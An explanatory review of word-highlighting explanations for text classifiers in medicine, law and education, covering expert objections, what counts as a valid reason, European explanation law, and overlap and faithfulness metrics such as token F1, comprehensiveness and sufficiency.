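In *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), Beckh, Studeny and colleagues looked more closely at the highlights from two of these networks, using 61 discharge summaries in which coders had marked 586 pieces of evidence. In about 80 per cent of cases, the better network highlighted at least one word that the coders had marked. Two team members then checked the cases with no overlap and found that in about half of them, the highlight had the same words as the marked evidence or very similar ones, such as "obese" for "obesity". These two had basic medical knowledge but were not coders, and they compared only the words, not the surrounding text.

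The 80 per cent figure doesn't reflect what coders see at work. It covers every code that the human coders had assigned, including the 212 cases, out of 586, in which the network would not have suggested the code. It leaves out codes that the network suggested wrongly, because nobody had marked evidence for them. A coder reviewing the network's suggestions would see the wrong codes but not the missed ones. Comparing the highlights with the marked evidence therefore can't show whether a highlight would help a coder notice a wrong code or make that code look convincing.

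### Five objections

The problems with highlights in medicine, law and education fall into five groups. These invented examples show how a clinician might object to a highlight for the label "pneumonia":

| Objection | Highlighted word | The clinician's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The word is irrelevant | "ward" | Patients are on wards for all sorts of reasons. |
| The word is relevant but incomplete | "lower", from "consolidation in the lower lobe" | Lower what? |
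| The highlight loses the context | "consolidation", from "no consolidation" | The note rules it out. |
| No rule connects the word to the label | "amoxicillin" | Doctors prescribe that for many infections. |
| The highlight suggests no action | "cough" | I know about the cough. What should I check next? |

Experts raised some of these objections themselves. In other cases, researchers noticed the problem and judged that it would trouble an expert.

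### Irrelevant words

Wong, Bulathwela and Cukurova (2025), in *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP*, studied conversations between students solving a problem together. They trained BERT to label what a student was doing with each remark, such as building a shared understanding of the problem or following the instructions for the exercise. A separate model labelled the student's mood. The team calculated SHAP values for remarks not used to train the models, averaged them for each word, and examined the 20 words with the largest values for each label.

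Some of the word lists made sense. The list for building a shared understanding included "radius", "diagram" and "angle", all from the problem. The list for following the instructions included "researcher" and "support", both from the instructions. The list for a negative mood included "huh", "impossible" and "confused".

The list for "regulating scripting", which means organising the team around the instructions, was much stranger. Eighteen of its 20 words counted against the label. The two that counted in favour were "02" and "ten", and the researchers could find no meaningful connection between these numbers and the label. Yet the model predicted this label relatively well, with an F1 score of 0.62 out of 1, the same as for building a shared understanding.

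This may be because the model recognises such remarks mainly by what they lack. The clearest example is the neutral mood. All 20 top words counted against it, and most of them also counted in favour of a negative mood. The researchers suggest that the model treats a remark as neutral if it contains no emotional words. That is a sensible way to recognise neutrality, but highlighting can't show it, because an absent word can't be coloured. A teacher would see a correct label with no visible reason for it, or with only a few weak and puzzling ones.

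"Alcohol" also scored highly for three labels related to solving the problem. The exercise asked students to calculate how wide a road had to be for vehicles to drive on it safely, and some had started talking about drink-driving. The researchers call the word spurious because it fits the conversation but does not show that a student was, for example, evaluating a solution. The model predicted all three labels badly, with an F1 score of 0.19 for one and zero for the other two, so "alcohol" may have scored highly because the model had learned very little about them.

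The researchers, not teachers, judged these words by comparing them with the meanings of the labels. A teacher might have objected to more of the words, or to fewer. Someone who had been in the classroom might know, for instance, that "02" was the number of a step in the exercise, which could make it a reasonable sign that a student was organising the work.

### Fragments

Cheng and colleagues looked at 50 highlights from the network trained on the coders' marks. The network highlighted exactly what the coders had marked in 30 of the 33 cases where they marked a single word, such as "asthma", but in only 3 of the 17 where they marked a longer phrase. It often highlighted only part of the phrase, such as "peptic" in "peptic ulcer disease" or "compartment" in "compartment syndrome of left lower extremity".

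Splitting words into tokens causes more of these fragments. Beckh and colleagues mention a highlight on "pirin", the second part of "aspirin". When a doctor typed "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" in capitals, the software split it into nine pieces, and neither network found the relevant ones. Beckh and colleagues recommend colouring whole words, which is easy and would make such highlights readable.

How much a fragment matters depends on the display. A coder who sees "peptic" coloured in a sentence will also read "ulcer disease" next to it, but has to guess if the software shows only a list of top words. The coders marked fragments themselves, sometimes choosing "effusions" where the full evidence was "bilateral pleural effusions". In one case, they marked "in the distant past" as evidence for a history of smoking, although the smoking itself was mentioned earlier in the sentence.

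Missing numbers are harder to repair. Before training CAML, Mullenbach and colleagues removed every token that contained no letters. The snippet that the physician rated highly informative for systolic heart failure therefore reads "ef of seen on recent echo". EF is the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, and the missing token is presumably its value. The physician may have accepted the snippet anyway because it also mentioned systolic dysfunction. But the classifier could not have used the value, and a clinician who wanted to know how weak the heart was would have to check the original document.

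### Lost context

The classifier that averages word embeddings gives the notes "consolidation no fever" and "no consolidation fever" the same probability of pneumonia, because they contain the same three words and so have the same average. Each word also gets the same score in both notes. A clinician would see a lung finding in the first note and a statement that the finding is absent in the second.

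Networks that process words in context can distinguish the two notes, but a highlight may not show whether they did. If "consolidation" is highlighted in the second note, the clinician can't tell whether the network ignored the "no" or accounted for it and predicted pneumonia because of the fever.

The description search made a mistake of this kind when it returned a normal "systolic" blood pressure as evidence of systolic heart failure. The word matched but referred to a different measurement. If only "systolic" had been highlighted, it would have looked like good evidence, but the physician could reject it because he also saw the neighbouring words.

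A word can also have a special meaning in an expert's workplace. Benjamin, Kinkeldey and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Strategies as an Empirical-Analytical Lens for Socio-Technical Contextualization*, held a three-hour workshop with six employees of a natural history institution. Their system grouped 81 research projects by the similarity of their descriptions, rather than classifying them, and listed the most influential words for each project and group. One participant objected to "zoology" appearing in the lists for two groups, because it was too large a topic at the institution. The system listed the word because it helped to sort the descriptions, but zoology was also the name of a department, so staff could think it showed which department the projects belonged to.

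### Missing rules

Beckh and colleagues found that the networks often highlighted a drug along with the disease, such as "acyclovir" with "shingles", or "ACE" (from the name of a type of blood-pressure drug) with "hypertension". One highlight for a depression code also included "anxiety". The researchers were unsure whether to count the drugs as evidence. A drug can have several uses, so it does not establish a diagnosis. If the patient was taking it before coming to hospital, it suggests the disease but should not be the main reason for the code. If a doctor prescribed it after making the diagnosis, it doesn't show why the diagnosis was right.

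The highlighted drug name is the same in each case. To decide whether it supports the code, a medical coder needs to know when the treatment began and which rule applies. For the classifier, it is enough that the drug and the code occur together.

Coding rules also restrict which documents can supply evidence. Cheng and colleagues explain that coders may use documents from a face-to-face visit with an authorised provider, such as progress notes and consultations, but not nursing notes. To code a procedure, they need a report of the procedure itself. A highlight could therefore mark the right words in a nursing note and still be useless to the coder. More than 37 per cent of the 302 patients' records lacked operative notes, so the coders could not mark evidence for those patients' procedures, even if other documents mentioned them.

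Lawyers face a similar problem when they search a company's documents for a lawsuit. They have to hand over every "responsive" document, meaning one that falls within the scope of a request from the other side, a subpoena or an investigation. *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues, 2019) describes how classifiers sometimes give a high score to a document with no obviously responsive content, which confuses the attorneys who review it. An attorney who knows the training documents well may be able to guess the reason, but can rarely tell which text was responsible. Highlighting that text would help, but the attorney would still have to connect it to the wording of the request, which the classifier may never have processed.

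### Nothing to do next

Wong and colleagues doubt that their word lists would help teachers improve their teaching. A list that includes "radius" and "diagram" may reassure a teacher that the model has picked up the topic, but it doesn't show how to help a group that is stuck. The researchers suggest using the lists instead as a warning not to rely on the model too much. They also suggest letting the model separate remarks about the problem from remarks about the instructions, which it does fairly well, and leaving the finer distinctions to teachers.

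In *Clearing the Air*, Oltmans (2023) asked clinicians in respiratory medicine what they would want from an explanation. The project focused on idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a chronic lung disease, and included a prototype that sorted patients' messages by topic and showed the words behind each choice. The clinicians wanted explanations that suited a particular task, had the right amount of detail and resembled human judgement. They preferred to think of AI as a colleague rather than a replacement. Their trust also depended on extensive testing of the system, which highlighted words in a single text cannot provide.

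These wishes are not evaluations of existing highlights, because Oltmans deliberately did not show the clinicians current explanation methods. The clinicians knew little about such methods, so Oltmans tried to infer their needs from their work instead. The study is also a master's thesis about one field of medicine. Still, the wish for testing fits developers' reports of the doctors who asked which medical data a model had learned from.

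A medical coder or document reviewer usually has a clear next step, which is to read the highlighted passage and accept or reject the label. A clinician choosing a treatment or a teacher deciding whether to step in has to work out what to do based on the label, and the highlighted words were not chosen to help with that.

### Where highlights work well

Highlights are most convincing when the text nearly states the label. Beckh and colleagues found that the networks' exact matches were often well-defined terms such as "anemia", "osteoarthritis" and "hypertension". In MDACE, the code for ordinary high blood pressure has 133 pieces of evidence but only eight different wordings. If the highlight falls on "hypertension", the coder needs no further explanation. The code for a history of nicotine dependence has 20 pieces of evidence with 19 different wordings, which makes it harder to recognize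 for both the classifier and the coder.

Easy codes are the minority. When the researchers compared the text the coders had marked as evidence with the official code descriptions, they found almost no words in common for most codes. They suggest that simple rules might be enough for the codes with a large overlap. The highlights that experts find most satisfying may therefore often be for predictions that hardly require a neural network.

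Longer passages can also help. In document review, a single responsive passage is enough to make a whole document responsive, and the document might be a spreadsheet of thousands of pages. Mahoney and colleagues therefore highlight passages, usually of 50 to 200 words, instead of single words. They divide a document into overlapping passages and score them in two ways. One is to run the classifier on the passage alone. The other is to remove the passage and measure how far the document's score falls:

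score of passage = (score of document − score without passage) / score of document

If the document scores 0.90 with the passage and 0.60 without it, the passage scores 0.33. If removing the passage raises the document's score, the passage scores zero. Each calculation makes up for a weakness in the other. For example, if an email states the same incriminating fact twice, removing one statement might hardly change the email's score. Both statements would then get low values, but each would still score highly on its own.

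In earlier experiments, the group had used a classifier trained on whole documents to find passages that people had marked as the reason for a label. The two highest-ranked passages in each document included close to half of the marked passages. Reading only those two could save an attorney a lot of reading, but skipping the rest of the document would be risky. The group also had an interest in the technology when it described what attorneys want. One member worked at a law firm, and the others worked at a consultancy that had built a document-review platform and used it in more than 130 legal matters.

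Experts who seem content with highlighted words may just be using them to finish a task. In the museum workshop, participants readily used the lists of top words to complete their tasks. One decided that a project belonged in a group because the words "glacial" and "extinction" fitted together. Another preferred the words that their pair had picked from the project descriptions, but dropped the objection and finished the task. Benjamin and colleagues worry that word lists may encourage people to accept a system's output too easily. A different display, which showed how well each project fitted its group, led participants to think more critically about the system. One said that "the machine doesn't know where to go" in the gaps between groups.

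The contrast between developers and experts is drawn from separate studies with different tasks and materials. The physician rated 14-word snippets from hospital records, and the coders marked evidence without judging any highlights. The data scientists who accepted strange patterns too readily were reading charts about incomes. Some of the difference between the professions may therefore come from the tasks and displays. To separate these effects, researchers would have to show both groups the same highlights on the same documents and ask everyone what the classifier had used and whether that justified the label.

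## What counts as a valid reason for a classification?

A "reason" for a classification can mean what caused the classifier to choose a label or the evidence that justifies the label. These can differ even when the label is right. For example, a tired doctor might diagnose pneumonia because the last three patients had it. If this patient's X-ray shows consolidation, there is good evidence for the diagnosis, but that evidence did not cause the doctor to make it. Readers who see highlighted words under the heading "reasons for this prediction" therefore have to guess whether the words are meant as causes or as justification.

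*Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes a distinction in ethics between explanatory reasons, which account for why someone acted, and justificatory reasons, which bear on the merits of the act. It argues that patients mainly need justification, because they care more about how a treatment will affect them than about how it works. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard complain that research on explainable AI rarely separates the two and favours explanation when it does. They describe a tool that highlights the parts of a breast scan that contributed most to a "high risk" result. Even if those parts look relevant, the highlights give a physician who disagrees with the result little reason to change her mind.

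*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of justification. Epistemic justification concerns whether a belief has good evidence or comes from a reliable process. Normative justification concerns whether an action fits the relevant values, and interpersonal justification means making the reasons available to someone else. For the pneumonia note, a doctor might ask whether the patient has pneumonia (epistemic), whether she should have antibiotics (normative), and how to show her that the treatment suits her (interpersonal). A label is a claim about the patient, so it needs epistemic justification before the other two questions arise.

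### The missing warrant

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided everyday arguments into parts. The data are the facts someone offers to support a claim. The warrant is the general rule that justifies the step from the data to the claim, and the backing is the evidence for that rule. In Toulmin's example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and the backing is nationality law. An argument may also have a rebuttal, which names the exceptions.

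The same scheme fits the two most important words in the pneumonia note:

| Part of the argument | "Consolidation" | "Ward" |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The note reports consolidation. | The note contains the word "ward". |
| Warrant | Consolidation in a patient with a fever and a cough usually means pneumonia. | Notes with "ward" usually have the pneumonia label. |
| Backing | Studies of patients, and knowledge of how infection fills the lung's air sacs | Word counts from two hospitals |
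| Rebuttal | Unless something else, such as blood, has filled the air sacs | Unless the note comes from another hospital |

A highlight supplies at most the data, and may not supply all of it, since "consolidation" could come from "no consolidation". A clinician who sees "consolidation" adds the warrant and backing from her training, probably without noticing, so the highlight seems to contain a complete argument. She has nothing to add to "ward", so that highlight seems empty. Yet the classifier calculated the two words' logits, 2.1 and 1.7, by the same arithmetic and without any rule about lungs, so her satisfaction with "consolidation" comes partly from her own knowledge.

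A developer could object that "ward" does have a warrant, since 74 per cent of the notes with that word in the invented dataset from two hospitals had the label. This supports a claim about how somebody labelled the note. But once we know which hospital the note came from, it doesn't support a claim about the patient's lungs, because within each hospital the word made no difference to the label.

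What counts as a valid reason also depends on the reader's profession. US coding guidelines base a diagnosis code on the doctor's statement that the patient has the condition. A coder therefore cannot assign the pneumonia code just because a scan shows consolidation, but can assign it if the doctor has written "pneumonia". A clinician still making the diagnosis would treat the consolidation as evidence and an earlier doctor's "pneumonia" as only an opinion to check. A highlight that satisfies one of these readers could therefore be useless to the other, even though the label is the same.

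### Rationales chosen by people and by models

Language researchers usually call a highlighted reason a "rationale", but the word's meaning has shifted. In 2007, Omar Zaidan and colleagues had people mark the passages in film reviews that supported a positive or negative label, and called these passages rationales. They then made copies of each review with a rationale removed, and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copies than about the original. These rationales were human reasons, and the person who marked one could supply the warrant for it if asked.

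Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola used the same word in 2016 for passages chosen by a model. Their system has two neural networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks some of the words, and a classifier then predicts the label from those words alone. Nobody marks any passages for it. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

prediction error + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

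where λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training discourages long and scattered selections. The design looks like a guarantee of faithfulness, since the classifier cannot use words that it never receives.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample. A black-box classifier, whose workings people cannot follow, classifies a whole review as positive or negative. A selector then passes the review's first word to a final classifier if the result was positive, or the first two words if it was negative. The final classifier only has to learn that one word means positive and two words mean negative. It will be about as accurate as the black box and does receive only the selected words, but the number of words is a code for the decision the black box has already made.

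Because anyone would notice that code, Zheng and colleagues change the selector so that it passes on the three most positive words after a positive decision and the three most negative after a negative one. The rationales now look very reasonable, although the black box still makes every decision. In the pneumonia case, a selector could decide on the label because of "ward" and then pass on "consolidation". The clinician would see a good medical reason, and deleting "ward" from the classifier's input would change nothing because the selector never passed it on.

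A neural selector could learn such a scheme by itself, since training rewards correct labels and short selections regardless of how the selector achieves them. To test whether people can understand what real selectors do, Zheng and colleagues trained two on sentences from film reviews, with five labels from very negative to very positive. They then replaced single words with synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Human raters checked 100 replacements and found that 91 preserved the sentiment, and that the same rationale still supported the label in all 91.

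The systems were less consistent. Even when the predicted label stayed the same, the selection changed after about 34 per cent of replacements in one system and 23 per cent in the other. In the first, more accurate system, over 70 per cent of these changes affected words other than the one the researchers had replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten of a system's decisions and then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 out of 80 right, when guessing would have given about 40.

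This is good evidence that the selectors were hard to understand, but not that they were sending codes. A selector might swap one adequate phrase for another. The systems were also weak classifiers, with accuracies of 47 and 43 per cent, and the student test was small. The counterexample is the stronger argument because it shows that the design cannot guarantee a reason, however well a particular system behaves.

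In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people attribute an intent to highlighted words, as they would if a colleague had underlined them. Readers assume that the words either sum up the important parts of the text or are the evidence that led to the decision, but the selector isn't trained to choose words for either purpose. An accurate account of which words reached the classifier can therefore still mislead readers, because they also draw conclusions about why the selector picked those words.

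They propose reversing the order, so that the model predicts the label from the whole text, then selects words to support that prediction, and finally checks that those words alone lead to the same label. Zheng and colleagues disagree, and want a selector to gather all the relevant evidence without favouring a label, leaving the decision to the classifier. They also warn that running a model on sentences with masked words can produce arbitrary results, because such sentences differ from its training texts. Both teams still reject the idea that a passage is a reason just because it was the classifier's only input.

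### Five tests

These arguments and the objections of coders and clinicians suggest five tests for a valid reason. The list combines sources that each cover only some of the tests.

| Test | Who can apply it | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the evidence. | A developer, by experiment | "Consolidation", if the system had already decided because of "ward" |
| The field admits evidence of this kind. | An expert who knows the field's rules | A diagnosis that appears only in a nursing note, for a medical coder |
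| A warrant connects the evidence to the label. | An expert | "Ward" |
| The evidence separates this label from the nearest alternative. | An expert, with data on both conditions | "Cough", if the alternative is bronchitis |
| The evidence is enough. | An expert who knows the cost of a mistake | "Consolidation" alone, if the treatment is risky |

The last two tests involve some arithmetic. The likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence separates a label from an alternative:

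likelihood ratio = P(evidence | label) / P(evidence | alternative)

Here P(evidence | label) is the share of cases with the label that show the evidence. Multiplying the odds of the label by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose that, among patients with certain symptoms, one has pneumonia for every nine with bronchitis, an infection of the airways, and that 80 per cent of each group have a cough. The ratio of those two percentages is 1, so a cough leaves the odds of pneumonia at 1 to 9, or a probability of 10 per cent. The word "cough" could have a high attribution score and a valid medical connection with pneumonia without helping the clinician determine which of the two illnesses this patient has.

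If consolidation appears in 80 per cent of the pneumonia patients and 4 per cent of the others, its ratio is 20. This raises the odds to 20 to 9 and the probability to 69 per cent, which might be enough for a doctor to start a safe antibiotic but not a dangerous treatment. A fever with a ratio of 3 would then raise the odds to 60 to 9 and the probability to 87 per cent, assuming that fever and consolidation are independent among patients with the same illness. Writing "consolidation" a second time should not change the odds, but the classifier that averages embeddings raises its score with each repetition.

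The choice of alternative can reverse the result. If the doctor is trying to tell pneumonia from bleeding into the lung, which can also cause consolidation, the ratio might be close to 1. A highlight can't show this because it gives one score per word and doesn't name the illness the doctor is trying to rule out.

Evidence can also pass the last four tests and fail the first, as did the text-search snippets that the physician approved in Mullenbach and colleagues' study. Such a snippet is still useful to a coder who only needs to find the evidence, but not to someone deciding whether to trust the classifier on the next patient.

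### Can a good record replace reasons?

Doctors could not always pass these tests themselves. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. Hatherley and colleagues report that the philosopher Alex John London uses such cases to defend opaque software. He argues that if accurate systems save lives, a blanket preference for simpler and less accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice".

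This position also has a warrant, but it applies to the classifier as a whole, and the argument doesn't require highlighted words. The data are that the classifier gave the label, the warrant is that its labels are usually right, and the backing is a series of tests on real patients.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism. In their example, medical staff can justifiably trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by a program if the program is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show this: checks against known solutions and experimental data, analysis of whether the results depend on quirks of the model, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

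They also doubt that tools such as heatmaps can make an opaque program transparent. Such a tool is itself a program, so users need a reason to trust it too. If its workings are also opaque, users have the same problem with the tool as with the original program. This argument applies to LIME or SHAP used on a neural network, but hardly to a classifier with an exact decomposition like SMER's, where anyone can check the arithmetic by hand.

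The reliability view faces the difficulty that a good record may not carry over to new conditions. In the two-hospital dataset, a program that gave the pneumonia label exactly when a note contained "ward" would be right 74 per cent of the time. At a third hospital, where half the notes have the label and "ward" is unrelated to it, the same program would be right half the time. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a similar change over time. A program correctly learns that patients who live near a toxic factory tend to have more serious cancers. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the program may continue to overestimate the risk, and some patients may have unnecessary surgery. They contrast this with aspirin, which keeps working in the same way.

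A reliabilist can answer that this calls for better testing, at more hospitals and at regular intervals. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) take this view in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. They argue that a clinician can compare a patient with the people in the training data, just as she would before applying the results of a drug trial, and that a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee that a program will work elsewhere. This reply is fair if the developers have recorded where the data came from. If they haven't, a strange highlight may be the first sign of a problem. Véliz and colleagues also doubt that the four kinds of evidence would expose unnecessary surgery, and think only randomised trials could.

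Accuracy also does not guarantee that patients benefit. Hatherley and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on how clinicians respond to a program. Clinicians may ignore a highly accurate program that they can't interpret, so a slightly less accurate one that they understand could do more good. Véliz and colleagues worry about too much trust instead, because people tend to overestimate the reliability of automated advice. They suggest that transparency might offer some protection, but treat this as an open question.

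Durán and Jongsma agree that a justified belief does not by itself justify acting on it, which matters when a label leads to treatment. In one of their examples, a program reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects. Both groups believe the program, and both say they are putting safety first.

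Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a patient called Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live until her granddaughter is born in six months. A reliable program recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort, because it maximises quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that combines length and quality of life. Neither Alice nor her doctor can tell whether the program predicts that chemotherapy would be unbearable or that it would fail before the birth. Even if the recommendation is right for her, she can't see why, and a doctor who simply passed it on would be making her choice for her. Highlighting "metastatic" in her notes would not help, because she needs to know how the treatment fits her priorities.

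This is a weaker objection to a pneumonia label, since a patient's priorities don't affect whether she has pneumonia. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* still argues that doctors must be able to explain diagnoses as well as treatments to respect patients' dignity and autonomy. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain. They think a doctor owes the patient an account of what the result means and what the options are.

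Blackman and Veerapen found no consensus or trend towards either side in the 34 publications they reviewed. They conclude that the case against letting opaque programs act alone is compelling, but that many arguments wrongly assume a doctor who uses such a program must rely on it exclusively. Reliability does seem enough to make a label worth taking seriously, but the doctor also needs evidence about the patient to tell whether this is one of the cases the program gets wrong.

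### Reasons relative to a purpose

A third position is that the quality of an explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define a prediction as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give them the information they need to draw the inferences their purpose requires. They compare this with understanding a fridge. Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh, but when it breaks he needs Jill, who understands it well enough to repair it.

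On this view, "ward" can be a good explanation for a developer and a poor one for a clinician. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) make a similar division in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*. They describe developers as typically knowing a lot about the technology and little about the field, and doctors and bankers as the reverse. They recommend attribution scores mainly for developers and auditors. For doctors and patients, they prefer counterfactuals, which show how a different input would have changed the result. They based these design recommendations on earlier research and did not test them on users.

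Nyrup and Robinson also explain why an expert may learn nothing from a word she understands perfectly. They imagine a program that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images. If the program relies on pixels scattered over several cameras, people can't connect its rule with anything they know about traffic. If it relies on a turn-off that leads to the junction, people can see why the rule works and predict that a diversion might cause errors. If it relies on a car park in another part of the city, people know exactly what the program uses but not why it matters.

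The first number in a word's embedding is like the scattered pixels, because it has no medical name. The word "ward" is like the car park. Telling the clinician which hospital uses "ward" would help her, but more detail about the calculation would not.

One objection is that this definition allows bad explanations. Nyrup and Robinson consider a family who believe in astrology and ask why a program predicts that a relative will not wake from a coma. If the only purpose were to give them a coherent story, the position of the stars would count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but say that people almost always also want the story to be true, and that giving a family only a comforting story could be manipulative. They think it is better to argue openly about which purposes matter than to hide the disagreement in a definition of "explanation".

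In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) have since come to describe explanation as an interaction rather than a transfer of information. They apply this view to attribution scores, interface design and classroom teaching about AI. They argue that an explanation's quality depends on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and circumstances, as well as on technical properties such as faithfulness. For the clinician, this would favour a display that lets her ask what else the note contains about the patient over one that only highlights four words.

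The pragmatist view helps decide which of the five tests matter for a given reader. A developer looking for faults may need only the first. A coder needs to know that the field accepts the evidence and that the evidence is enough to support the code. But an explanation can be useful without justifying the classification. Seeing "ward" highlighted can help a developer find a fault, but the word is still not evidence of pneumonia, and a clinician's purpose normally includes getting the diagnosis right.

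### What European law requires

European law gives people a right to some explanations, mainly so that they can contest a decision. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed the customer's credit. According to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that EU data protection law requires. The dispute then reached the EU's Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

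In February 2025, the court ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A passage quoted by datenschutz-notizen, a data protection blog, requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, this explanation replaces disclosure of the algorithm itself, and judges can examine material in private if it involves trade secrets.

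The words "actually applied" effectively require a faithful explanation, so a plausible story about the decision would not be enough. A list of influential inputs would probably also fall short, because it gives no principle. The principle need not be good, however. A company could comply by admitting that it used a foolish rule, and the customer would then have grounds to challenge that rule. The right concerns automated decisions, so it may not cover a classifier that only advises a doctor.

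Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person seriously affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk AI systems can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These systems are listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and the administration of justice, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Diagnostic software usually counts as a medical device and comes under separate provisions, so Article 86 would probably not apply to most pneumonia classifiers.

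It is uncertain when people can start using this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. AKOS (2026), Slovenia's communications regulator, reports that amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amendments postpone sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its original date appears to stand. However, the postponed sections contain the rules that define a high-risk system, and it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before those rules apply.

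The same postponed sections contain Article 13, which requires that users can interpret a high-risk system's output, and Article 14, on human oversight. In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight experts in law, compliance and technology about these requirements. The experts agreed that explanations must suit their audience, but found the Act vague about what counts as an explanation. One said that tools like SHAP were too technical for most users. Several feared that companies would adopt superficial explanations just to comply. The team approached 50 people, and most of the eight they interviewed worked in private companies, so the findings reflect some practitioners' concerns and can't establish how courts will read the Act.

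Policy documents offer slightly more detail. *The Right to Explanation in AI* lists four principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An explanation should give the reasoning behind a decision, make sense to its recipient, accurately describe how the system reached its conclusion, and make the system's limits clear. A highlight on "ward" could meet all four if a developer added a sentence about the two hospitals, but it would still give the clinician no reason to believe that the patient has pneumonia.

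## How can agreement between highlights and expert reasons be measured?

MDACE, the records in which medical coders marked their evidence, is one of several datasets that let researchers compare highlights with people's reasons. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven such datasets, ranging from film reviews to reports of medical trials, and proposed measures that many later studies use. Some of these measures assess plausibility by comparing highlights with people's marks, while others assess faithfulness by running the classifier on altered texts.

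### Overlap with an expert's marks

Token F1 combines precision, the share of highlighted tokens that the expert marked, with recall, the share of marked tokens that the method highlighted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an expert marks only "consolidation" in the note "consolidation ward ward the". Highlighting only that word gives an F1 of 1, and highlighting only the two occurrences of "ward" gives an F1 of 0. Highlighting those three tokens together gives a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so the F1 is 0.5.

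A second measure is less strict about where a phrase begins and ends. It divides the number of tokens shared by the highlight and the expert's phrase by the number that appear in at least one of them, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5. If the expert marks "consolidation in the lower lobe", a highlight on "the lower lobe" shares three of the five tokens and matches. A highlight on "lower lobe" shares only two and does not match, although a clinician would hardly notice the difference between the two highlights.

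Both measures need a cut-off, because attribution methods score every token. DeYoung and colleagues highlight the top-scoring tokens, up to the average number that people marked in the dataset. To avoid choosing a cut-off, they also use AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the tokens people marked rank near the top.

A low score has several possible causes. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) note that the highlight may misrepresent the classifier, the classifier may be inaccurate, or it may reason differently from people. The human marks can also be incomplete. For example, a coder may mark only one of several mentions of hypertension. To address this, DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive marks for some of their texts.

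### Removing and keeping words

The two faithfulness measures need no expert. They compare the label's probability for the full text with its probability after an alteration:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it should make the classifier less confident. Its sufficiency score should be low, despite the name, because the classifier should lose little confidence when given only the rationale. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) specifies that both scores use the label the classifier chose for the full text, even if it chooses another for the altered text.

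The pneumonia classifier gives the full note a probability of 0.786.

| Rationale | F1 with the expert | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both "ward" tokens | 0 | 0.711 | 0.075 | 0.846 | −0.060 |
| "consolidation" | 1 | 0.738 | 0.048 | 0.891 | −0.105 |
| "the" | 0 | 0.862 | −0.076 | 0.426 | 0.360 |

"Ward" scores better on comprehensiveness, even though it has no overlap with the expert's marks. "Consolidation" scores slightly better on sufficiency, but both words pass that test because each gives a higher probability alone than the full text does. The test is easy to pass when a classifier averages embeddings, since any word with a logit above the note's 1.3 will do so.

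"Ward" also leads only because it appears twice. Removing just one occurrence lowers the probability to 0.763, a comprehensiveness of 0.023, less than half that of "consolidation". Sun therefore adjusts the number of explanations so that every method alters the same number of tokens. Sun's version of comprehensiveness also counts only whether the predicted label changes. By that standard neither word matters on its own, because the classifier predicts pneumonia unless both are removed.

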